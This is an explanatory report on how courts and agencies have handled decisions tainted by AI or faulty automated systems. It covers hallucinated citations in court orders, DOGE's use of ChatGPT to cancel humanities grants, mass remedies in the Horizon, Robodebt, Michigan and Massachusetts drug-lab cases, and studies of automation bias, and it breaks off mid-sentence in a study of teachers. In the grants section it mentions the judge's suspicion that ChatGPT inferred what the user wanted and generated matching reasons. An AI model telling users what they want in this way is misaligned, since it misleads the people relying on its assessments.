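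The Supreme Court found that nine citations in the order referred to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. At the hearing, Leslie said she did not believe they had been in her draft, which someone had since revised. The justices pointed out that the same cases appeared in the state's briefs. She later admitted using AI and listed twelve more bad citations from her filings in the trial court.

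In May 2026 the Supreme Court vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one, without false citations or a draft from either side. It also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. Payne's conviction stayed in place, and the court did not decide whether she should have a new trial. No justice objected to vacating the order. Justice LaGrua, joined by Justice Colvin, dissented in part only because they thought the court should not have admonished the elected district attorney, who had apologised and disciplined Leslie. The majority answered that it had admonished the office, not the individual.

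An American appeals court can usually uphold a lower court's ruling for a reason the lower court did not give. The Georgia justices could therefore have examined Payne's arguments themselves and let the refusal stand if those arguments were weak. Instead, they cancelled the order, and the only reason they gave was the false citations.

One argument for that approach is practical. A new order takes a judge some time to write, while a new trial would mean recalling the witnesses. When a decision is easy to make again, starting over may take less work than a long argument about whether the error mattered. But Payne has to wait longer for an answer and may get the same one.

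The Quebec Superior Court also appealed to principle, quoting an Ontario judge, Myers, who wrote that a decision based on fake laws would be an "egregious miscarriage of justice". Myers was criticising a lawyer's false citations, but the argument is stronger when the false law appears in the decision itself. The losing side cannot tell from such a decision why it lost or whether an appeal is worthwhile.

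Two federal trial judges had already cancelled flawed orders of their own in 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix, then withdrew the ruling after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, cancelled an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

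Wingate's corrected order blocked the law again. This suggests, but only weakly, that the AI errors had not changed the result, because a judge who has publicly announced a decision may be reluctant to reverse it. The Quebec court avoided this problem by requiring a new arbitrator. An office reconsidering a refusal can avoid it by giving the file to an official who does not know how the first one decided.

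### When the person in charge did not decide

In October 2025, an appeal court in Esquel, in Argentine Patagonia, treated a judge's delegation to AI as sufficient reason to annul a criminal conviction. The judge had convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment still contained a line from ChatGPT offering a reworked section ready to copy and paste. The appeal court held that a judge may not hand the task of deciding to a machine, and that nobody could tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own. It ordered a new trial before a different judge.

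The appeal court did not weigh the evidence to see whether another judge would have convicted the man anyway. On the reasoning of *Sullivan v. Louisiana*, there was no valid verdict to examine. This also helps explain why the defendant in Esquel got a new trial and Payne, in Georgia, did not. AI had affected the judgment that convicted the Esquel defendant, but only a later order in Payne's case.

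The weak point in the Esquel ruling is the evidence. The leftover line proves that the judge used a chatbot on one section, but the chatbot may only have rephrased what the judge had already written. The appeal court's best answer is that the judge created the uncertainty and the defendant should not suffer for it. That argument puts the burden of proof on the judge, and a judge with saved drafts or a record of the chat might meet that burden.

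Canada's Federal Court has rejected similar complaints about Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that immigration officers use to process applications. It gathers an applicant's details from the department's case system into one view. As the Quebec Superior Court explains, the Federal Court dismissed challenges in 2023 and 2025 because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. In the 2023 case, *Haghshenas*, the judge added that what matters is a decision's reasonableness, whether or not AI contributed to it. The immigration department says that Chinook uses no AI for decision-making and that officers always review everything an applicant submits.

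That assurance comes from a press release and describes what officers are supposed to do. Even if they do it, the finding that a person decided does not show that the tool had no influence. A delegation test would miss the kind of error that occurred in the US veterans' system, where blood pressure software made no decisions but an official apparently granted an increase because the software's summary sheet left out a reading.

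American courts have said little about AI-written arbitration awards. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost an arbitration against a video game company alleged that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write the award. A federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not rule on the allegation or on what should follow if it was true.

### Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

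In May 2026 Judge McMahon, a federal judge in New York, voided more than 1,400 decisions to cancel grants in a single ruling. The grants were worth over 100 million dollars and came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds research, museums and archives. The opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes how two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, chose which grants to cancel in March 2025.

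NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other topics the new administration opposed. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, wanted to find more grants to cancel, so he pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI. He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

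ChatGPT answered yes for a project to preserve recordings of Boston Pops concerts and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme for veterans and other residents in West Texas. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists of grants to cancel.

#### The legal grounds

The judge ruled against the government on three grounds, none of which was that ChatGPT had made mistakes:

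- The government had punished grant holders for viewpoints it disliked and for their perceived association with the Biden administration, which violated the First Amendment.
- It had selected grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, which violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.
- DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress had given authority over them to NEH's chairperson.

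The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, had asked DOGE to spare some projects, but wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". DOGE staff then sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom, which McMahon called a "fig leaf". This third ground concerns delegation to people who had no authority, so it would have applied even if Fox had never opened ChatGPT and had carefully read every application.

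The plaintiffs also argued that the agency acted arbitrarily because it did not consider each grant individually. That argument comes closest to a complaint about careless use of AI, but the court did not base its final judgment on it.

McMahon also held that it did not matter whether ChatGPT's labels were correct. Cancelling a grant because of its viewpoint was unlawful whether the government had understood the project or misread it, so the terminations would have been void even if every label had been accurate.

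A reviewer who applied an outcome test only to ChatGPT's mistakes could have concluded that the false labels were harmless and missed that the whole exercise was unlawful. DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants as related to DEI, but it also cancelled more than 300 without that label and kept only about 40 from the Biden years. McDonald had asked DOGE to keep any project whose listed explanation showed no connection to DEI, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. So for many projects, a correct "no" from ChatGPT would probably not have saved the grant.

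#### What the judge said about AI

The government's lawyers suggested that any discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and that when officials adopt its classifications, they become the government's own. This answer affected the result by defeating an excuse, but it does not mean that using AI makes a decision void. The judge also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and generated reasons to match. A chatbot might plausibly do this, but the ruling did not depend on it.

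The Quebec court treated AI as an outsider to whom the arbitrator passed the work, while McMahon refused to treat it as a separate actor. The two views are consistent because the first concerns who made a decision and the second concerns who is responsible for it. For example, a benefits office could not avoid responsibility for a refusal by blaming its AI assistant, but that responsibility would not prove that an official had considered the claim.

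The plaintiffs might never have learned how DOGE used ChatGPT if the judge had accepted the government's first account. The government initially produced 27 documents as the complete record, with no mention of AI. After the judge ordered it to produce more, it handed over about 3,700 others, which revealed ChatGPT's role. Even McDonald had not known about it. A rule that requires people to prove AI changed their result is of little use to them if they can't find out that anyone used it.

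The judge declared the terminations without legal effect and ordered the government to withdraw the notices. The order does not require immediate payment, and NEH may still act against a grant on lawful grounds. Because this is a trial court's ruling, it does not bind other courts. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal about the closure of NEH offices and programmes, which an appeal court was due to hear on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). That appeal does not challenge the ruling on the grants.

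### The European test of strong reliance

EU data protection law offers a test based on reliance. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A bank can seem to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each refusal.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency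 would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender could say that a person had made the decision but be unable to explain the score itself.

Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person must also have safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

The test does not require anyone to show that the score was wrong, or that the bank would have lent the money with a different score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. That is good but not conclusive evidence of reliance on the score, because a bank that ignored the score and looked only at unpaid debts would refuse many of the same people. Better evidence would come from cases in which the score and the rest of the file supported different decisions.

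The test would apply most clearly to the benefits office if its assistant rated each claim or recommended a refusal. It applies less clearly to an assistant that only copies an income from a payslip, since that figure is not a prediction or an assessment of the person. The Court did not cancel the loan refusal. Its ruling determines when people have certain protections, but not what should happen to past decisions made without them.

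### Effect, reliance or delegation

The table sorts these cases by what each court treated as sufficient. It omits *LaPaglia* because the court never reached that question.

| Decision | What was sufficient | Did anyone examine the effect on the result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec arbitration award | Delegation, shown by central reliance on invented authorities | Yes, by inference from their importance | Annulled |
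| Order in Payne's case | False citations in the order | No | Vacated, conviction left in place |
| Neals and Wingate orders | Errors in the text | No | Withdrawn by the judges |
| Esquel conviction | Delegation alone | No | Annulled, new trial |
| Canadian visa decisions | Delegation alleged but not found | Not as a separate question | Upheld |
| Humanities grants | Unconstitutional reasons and lack of authority, not AI use | No | Voided |
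| SCHUFA credit score | Strong reliance | No | Data protection rights apply |

None of the courts that cancelled a decision made the challenger prove that the result would have been different. That is much more generous to challengers than *Strickland* or *Shinseki v. Sanders*. The difference may come partly from which cases reach court. Anyone who reads a decision closely can spot an invented precedent or a stray line from a chatbot. But a misread payslip produces an ordinary-looking refusal that states a believable income, so the applicant may see no grounds for complaint until the office admits the flaw.

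Suppose the benefits office refused three people after its assistant overstated their incomes. Ana's official signed the refusal without opening any documents, but Ana's true income is above the limit anyway. Ben's official studied the whole file and made a genuine decision, but trusted the assistant's figure. Ben's true income is below the limit. Carla's official checked her address and refused her because she lives outside the district.

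Carla's refusal stands under every test. A reliance test would cancel both Ana's and Ben's, because the assistant's figure was central to each. An outcome test would cancel only Ben's, and a delegation test only Ana's. An office that copied only the rule from Esquel would therefore redo Ana's refusal, which was correct on the income, and leave in place Ben's, which wrongly denied him a benefit.

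## What happened when thousands of past decisions shared one faulty source?

Most courts that have ruled on AI so far had only one decision to deal with, but an office with a flawed assistant may have thousands. Public authorities have faced this problem before. A chemist in Massachusetts faked drug tests, the Horizon accounting software showed false losses in British post offices, and automated systems in Australia and Michigan wrongly accused benefit claimants of taking too much money. These cases are good evidence of what can go wrong when an organisation reviews tainted decisions one at a time, although none involved an AI assistant of today's kind. There may be too many cases, the records may be gone, and the people affected may never come forward.

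### The Massachusetts drug laboratories

Annie Dookhan tested suspected drugs for criminal cases at the Hinton state laboratory in Boston. She would group samples that looked alike, test a few and report results for all of them. At least a few times, she turned a negative sample into a positive one. Allegations about her work surfaced in June 2011, and she confessed in August 2012. Her misconduct potentially tainted more than 40,000 cases. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Kevin Bridgeman & others vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), she acknowledged that she might not be able to identify which samples she had tested properly.

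A defendant might be unable to prove that Dookhan had faked the result in their own case. In 2014 the court removed part of what defendants who had pleaded guilty would normally have to prove. If Dookhan had signed the drug certificate before the plea, the court presumed serious government misconduct, and prosecutors could not rebut this. The defendant still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have gone to trial if they had known about her misconduct. The court thought this fair because defendants had evidence about their own pleas, while nobody could reconstruct what she had done with each sample. A benefits office that has lost its logs could similarly presume that the assistant's figure was wrong and investigate only whether a wrong figure would have affected the decision.

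But defendants had to file a motion to benefit from the presumption, and most did not. In 2015 the court promised that nobody who won a new trial would face a heavier charge or sentence than before. In September 2016 prosecutors sent about 21,000 letters. By late October, defendants had filed 20 motions.

The prosecutors thought many people did not want to reopen "a closed chapter in their lives". The court doubted this and found the letters wholly inadequate. The envelope carried the name of a claims company and could easily be mistaken for junk mail, and 5,767 letters came back undelivered. The letter didn't mention the right to a lawyer. The Spanish version translated "vacated" with a word for moving out of a building, and its phrase for the criminal clerk's office meant the office of a clerk who was also a violent felon. Justice Lenk, who agreed with the court's decision, noted that in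 five years the state had dealt with fewer than 2,000 of an estimated 20,000 or more cases.

Defence lawyers asked the court to cancel all the convictions. The court refused in January 2017 because cancelling them all would have meant presuming that Dookhan's misconduct had harmed every defendant. Instead, it gave prosecutors 90 days to review their lists. For each conviction, they had to either drop the case permanently or certify that they had enough evidence that didn't depend on Dookhan's work, such as a new test of the drugs or an earlier admission by the defendant. They also had to pay for proper notices to everyone whose conviction they wanted to keep.

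In April a judge dismissed 21,587 cases that prosecutors had agreed to drop, as the court announced in *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017). That was nearly nine in ten of the cases on the lists. The court had rejected mass cancellation, but it got a similar result by requiring prosecutors to find evidence to keep a conviction, where previously a conviction stood unless the defendant came forward. Prosecutors often had little reason to try, since about 62 percent of the convictions were for possession alone and nearly all the defendants had finished their sentences. The dismissals therefore do not show that the defendants were innocent.

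#### Drawing a line by date and type of drug

The court went further in 2018, in a case about a second chemist, Sonja Farak. She had been taking drugs from the state laboratory in Amherst, often while at work, and replacing some of what she stole with soap, candle wax or baking soda. Prosecutors had already agreed to drop about 8,000 cases in which she had signed the certificate, but she had also tampered with samples that her colleagues tested.

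Defence lawyers wanted the court to cancel every drug conviction based on the laboratory's work since Farak arrived in 2004. Local prosecutors wanted to cancel only the convictions in cases she had signed. The state's Attorney General proposed a case-by-case review of samples tested from June 2012, because Farak said she began stealing from colleagues' samples that summer. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court did not trust that date. Investigators could not match the thefts she described to any samples in the laboratory's database, and she had told a therapist in 2009 that she was already taking drugs from samples sent for testing.

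The court chose 1 January 2009 because it was around the time Farak ran low on the laboratory's bottle of methamphetamine, which chemists used for comparison, and turned to other supplies. It cancelled every conviction based on drugs tested at the laboratory from that date, whoever had tested them. For earlier years it cancelled only methamphetamine convictions, because there was no evidence that her thefts from the bottle had affected tests for other drugs. Defendants did not have to prove anything about their particular samples. The court imposed this stronger remedy partly because two state prosecutors had withheld evidence about Farak and misled a judge.

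An office could draw a similar line by software version and document type. The Farak case is also a warning against starting from the first date someone admits to, because the flaw may be older.

The state later agreed to return fines and fees. About 31,000 people were to share roughly $14 million and receive at least $150 each, according to State House News Service. The New Bedford Light's *Wrongfully convicted drug defendants await possible $10M payback* reported that officials had spent more than two years working out what each person was owed because the courts' payment records were so poor. It put the total cost of dealing with the scandal at more than $40 million if a judge approved the settlement.

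### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office installed Horizon across its branches in 2000. The software calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, and its faults sometimes produced a shortfall when nothing was missing. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches could not dispute a figure within the system. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) explains that the Post Office made them pay any shortfall unless they could prove they were not responsible for it. Some entered false figures to hide shortfalls they could not pay. The Post Office also acted as prosecutor, and Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) estimates that it prosecuted 736 people between 2000 and 2014.

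These convictions then became evidence that Horizon worked. A Post Office manager wrote in 2010 that the record of prosecutions supported the view that the sub-postmasters were guilty and the software was sound. The manager also warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, which could raise questions about past convictions. The Post Office did not commission such a review until 2012. A benefits office would make the same circular argument if it took a low number of successful appeals as proof that its assistant was accurate.

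#### The Court of Appeal's test

In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon's faults had created a material risk of false shortfalls. Two years later, the Court of Appeal heard 42 appeals and quashed the convictions in what it called "Horizon cases". The court's summary, *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), defines these as cases in which the reliability of Horizon data was essential to the prosecution and there was no independent evidence of an actual loss. Thirty-nine of the appeals met this test. The court upheld the convictions in the other three because it found that the data had not been essential.

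The sub-postmasters could win their appeals if the prosecution had depended on unreliable figures and the Post Office had neither investigated properly nor disclosed the known problems. They did not have to show that a bug had affected their own branch, which would often have been impossible. The court said the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof at the original trials by treating the shortfall shown by the computer as a real loss that the accused had to disprove.

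This is probably the most useful of the courts' tests for an office with a flawed assistant, because it considers both how much the decision depended on the output and whether other evidence supports the decision. But someone still has to read every file, and in Britain someone first had to bring the case to court.

#### The 2024 Act

By early 2024 the courts had quashed fewer than 100 sub-postmasters' convictions, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage*. The Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill Explanatory Notes* (2024) gives the government's reasons for stepping in with a new law. Some cases were over twenty years old, and in many the evidence no longer existed. Some victims had died, and many others had lost faith in the system and would not appeal.

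On 24 May 2024, Parliament quashed all the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions:

- The alleged offence took place between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018.
- The charge was theft, fraud, false accounting or a similar offence.
- The person worked in a post office business, and the charge was connected with that work.
- The branch was using Horizon at the time.
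- The prosecutor was one of those listed in the Act, such as the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service.
- The Court of Appeal had not already considered the conviction.

The government chose conditions that officials could apply without using judgement, because it didn't want ministers or their staff deciding who was guilty. Officials still had to find the convictions. By late November they had assessed 875 people and identified 561 with at least one conviction quashed by the Act, according to figures published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry.

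Unlike the Court of Appeal, Parliament did not require the Horizon data to have mattered to the case. Someone filmed taking cash from the till could be cleared if the branch was using Horizon. The three people whose appeals had failed could not be cleared, but others with equally strong evidence against them could, because they had never appealed. Fixed conditions also leave people out for reasons unrelated to the flaw. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, is not on the list of prosecutors. It had brought roughly 100 cases against sub-postmasters and was still reviewing them in July 2026, as Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported.

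People whose convictions the Act quashed could claim £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) put total compensation at more than £1.7 billion, with about 87 percent of claims settled and an application deadline the following summer. That total also covers sub-postmasters who were never convicted. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) argues that the claims process was slow and adversarial, so people had to fight over their losses even though they no longer had to prove their innocence.

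### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income benefit recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If nobody explained a difference, the agency spread the annual figure evenly over the year, as Services Australia acknowledges. But many recipients did not have steady earnings, a problem discussed in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

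Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year's earnings were A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The calculation therefore showed the student earning A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and produced a debt.

The software worked as the government had designed it, so testing it for bugs would have found nothing wrong. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the official inquiry found the scheme inaccurate and concluded that it did not comply with social security law. The government had raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for that inquiry.

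Recipients had to disprove the debts, and some could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. Others challenged their debts and won. Yet Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Each ruling helped the person who brought the case, but the agency kept using averaging on everyone else. An office that corrects refusals only when applicants appeal could likewise keep using a faulty method for years.

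In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt it had raised "in whole or part" through averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Officials needed to know only how the agency had calculated a debt, not what the person owed. Even a debt based on averaging for two fortnights and on payslips for ten was reduced to zero. The government also reached a A$1.2 billion settlement (The New Daily, 2023). Individuals got little beyond refunds and cancelled debts. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says 54 percent of those compensated received less than A$300.

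#### Michigan's two reversal rates

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The system made some fraud findings on its own and flagged other claims and referred them to an investigator. The penalty could be four times the amount claimed, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it, according to Government Technology.

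The state's employment agency eventually rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It published the results in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

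The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, described by the Associated Press (2017).

The agency did not choose at random which cases to refer, so we can't conclude from these figures that the investigators caught about half of the computer's mistakes. The referred cases may have been stronger from the start, and staff had also contacted the claimants, who could correct some errors themselves. Measuring how often people catch a system's mistakes requires an experiment.

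Human involvement did not guarantee a sound decision, because an official who accepts the same faulty method as the computer is not an independent check on it. The agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains many of the reversals. In 72 percent of the reversed cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged a person's wages over three months to show that they were working in weeks when they claimed benefits. This was much the same mistake as in Australia.

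Michigan's review also shows that an organisation can re-examine tens of thousands of decisions individually. The agency did not wait for claimants to apply, and it finished two years after the automatic findings stopped. When a finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. Like the Massachusetts prosecutors, the agency had to find untainted evidence or give up the case.

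Compensation took much longer. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but claimants who had sued in 2015 did not get final approval for a separate $20 million settlement until January 2024. Legal News explains that a 2019 court ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first collected money before 9 March 2015. Just over 3,000 people shared the settlement, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* by Pitt Law, the claimants' law firm.

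### Does mass cancellation clear too many people?

Cancelling a whole class of decisions without reviewing each one also clears people who were rightly found liable. Kevin Hollinrake, the British minister responsible for the Horizon Act, accepted that it was "likely to exonerate a number of people who were, in fact, guilty", according to the Institute for Government's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*. He still called it the "least worst option".

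Nobody knows how many guilty people the Act cleared. The Court of Appeal upheld three of 42 convictions in 2021, or about 7 percent, but a review commission had already screened those cases for strong grounds of appeal, so the proportion of guilty people could be higher among those who never appealed. It also depends on what counts as guilt. A sub-postmaster who falsified accounts to hide a false shortfall caused by Horizon would have had no reason to do so without the flaw.

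As a safeguard, the government required anyone who claimed compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the offence. Anyone who lies in that statement can face a fraud charge. This may deter some guilty people, but it is a weak check where the evidence has disappeared, because proving the statement false would be just as hard as proving the original offence.

Critics also argued for less drastic ways to clear innocent people. England's most senior judge, Baroness Carr, told members of Parliament that the courts could cope with the appeals. The legal commentator David Allen Green suggested making the review commission's process easier, having the Post Office routinely support appeals, and paying compensation without waiting for a court to quash the conviction. These changes would have done more for people who had evidence and were willing to appeal than for people who had no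 evidence and no longer trusted the courts. The government gave that lack of evidence and loss of trust as its reasons for the Act.

In Massachusetts, the argument was about who should judge the cases. Daniel Conley, the district attorney in Boston, welcomed the 2017 ruling, saying that prosecutors were "best situated to assess the viability of their cases" (Suffolk County District Attorney's Office, 2017). The court had two objections to cancelling all the convictions. If prosecutors could bring the charges again, some people would face a new trial they had never asked for. If prosecutors could not, the result would be unfair to defendants who had won a new trial earlier and then been convicted again.

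In the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Bridgeman Petitioners and CPCS Reply Brief* (2016), the defendants' lawyers answered that the state could not shift the burden of its own failure onto defendants by calling it a chance for "self-determination". The Boston Bar Association's *SJC Takes a Big Step Toward Closure* pointed out that many tainted convictions would survive by default under individual review. Justice Hines, who dissented in 2017 and would have dismissed every case, argued that public safety counted for little when most defendants had already served their sentences. They could still lose a job, a home or the right to stay in the country because of a drug conviction.

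The critics were right that a blanket rule gives the wrong result in some cases. But their alternative, leaving decisions in place until someone complains, is also a blanket rule, and it favours the organisation that made the mistake. Michigan and the 2017 Massachusetts ruling offer a better compromise, in which the organisation examines every case itself and cancels those it cannot support with untainted evidence. The EMA treated the generics tested by GVK Biosciences in much the same way. This approach is less suitable when the organisation has lost so many records that the outcome depends on which files happened to survive.

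Sometimes an organisation can also cancel only the part of a decision that the flaw affected. Most of the Michigan claimants whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to deceive anyone. The agency could withdraw the accusation of fraud without saying that they had been entitled to the money.

Each rule would cancel a different set of the three refusals in the invented benefits office. If the office cancelled every refusal made while the assistant was in use, as Parliament did with Horizon convictions, it would cancel all three, including Carla's, which depended only on her address. A rule like the one for Robodebt would cancel Ana's and Ben's, because the assistant's figure contributed to both. Under the 2017 Massachusetts rule, the office would cancel Ben's refusal and keep Carla's. It would also keep Ana's if it still had payslips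 showing that she earned too much.

The office can apply only some of the lessons from these four episodes. Cancelling a conviction, debt or fraud penalty helps people immediately, but a refused applicant still needs a new decision, so a blanket rule saves the office much less work. None of the episodes supports cancelling approvals as a group without checking each case.

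## How often does a wrong AI recommendation change what people decide?

Researchers elsewhere have measured more directly how often people catch a computer's mistakes, which Michigan's reversal rates could not show. Most of their studies were experiments, and one used a real fault in a working system. The computer's output made almost no difference in some studies, but in others wrong advice led most people to the wrong answer.

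Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing other information. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes two kinds of mistake it can cause. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when a benefits official refuses an eligible applicant because the system overstated their income. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also ignore correct advice from a tool, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

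### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county investigates. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. It used welfare, criminal justice and health records to predict whether a child would go into care outside the home or someone would call about the child again. If any child's score for going into care reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, though staff could drop it with a supervisor's approval.

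The county later discovered that the tool's live database queries had sometimes returned zeros instead of the real values, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen (F, the flawed output) with scores recalculated from the correct records (a good estimate of S, the sound output). The estimate was imperfect because some records had changed for ordinary reasons, such as a new suspect in the case. Most of the scores staff saw were right or nearly right.

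The researchers excluded calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals, each covering one call and sometimes several children. Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. If they had relied on the flag alone, the two rates would have been the same.

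Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose risk the tool had understated, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, because social workers accepted more than half of the investigated families with understated scores for services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range. For overstated scores, the researchers found a clear difference only in the highest range. That is less encouraging for the benefits office, whose assistant overstates incomes.

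#### Why staff could compensate

Hotline staff heard the call and could look up the correct history in the county's records. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these reasons partly from discussions with the county but could not test them, and did not know whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

The tool also showed only a number, without the facts behind it. If staff had seen a list of those facts, they might have noticed the zeros, or they might have decided they no longer needed to open the records. A benefits assistant that prints a neat summary of each applicant's documents creates the same risk that staff won't open the documents themselves.

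#### What the study cannot show

Staff investigated 57 percent of the wrongly flagged cases, but nobody knows how many they would have investigated without the flag. Assuming the flag never discouraged an investigation, it changed about 7 decisions in every 100 if staff would have investigated half of these cases anyway, and about 27 if they would have investigated only 30 percent. The county investigated around 45 percent of all the cases studied, but wrongly flagged families may still have been at higher risk than average, so that rate is a poor guide. Decisions from before August 2016 do not help either, because the researchers could not reproduce the fault on older cases to see which ones it would have flagged.

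After the tool arrived, staff investigated 71 percent of cases whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, up from 58 percent, which suggests that the flag influenced them. Yet they investigated these cases about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of going into care was more than 12 points too low. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the flag caused the rise, staff should have investigated less often when it was wrongly missing. Perhaps something in those calls alarmed staff enough to make up for the missing flag, but there is no way to tell from the study.

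De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that such faults are common and that Allegheny was unusual in disclosing one. An organisation whose staff had followed every wrong score might be less willing to let researchers study it, so published cases may overstate how often staff reject wrong scores.

### Judges with and without a risk score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares decisions a judge made with and without a risk-assessment tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores with a recommendation only in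 even-numbered cases. This in effect assigned the tool at random, which made the comparison possible.

Overall, in the trial's first 1,891 cases, the judge accepted a signed promise almost equally often with the printout (705 of 948 cases, or 74.4 percent) and without it (705 of 943, or 74.8 percent). The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record.

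The trial added no errors to the scores, so it measured the effect of the tool rather than the effect of a flaw in it. A score that usually confirms the judge's view will change few decisions, but it might change more if it were badly wrong. An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. The printout may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but the evidence was only suggestive.

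The trial also shows why agreement with a tool is poor evidence of its influence. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that judges with the printout followed the recommendation about 70 percent of the time (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). Decisions were much the same without the printout, so that figure does not measure how much the tool changed them.

### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

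*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests whether people correct the same mistake less often when they think an AI made it. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers also saw which of the five answers were correct, which made the right mark easy to work out. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system, and then asked for the teacher's own mark.

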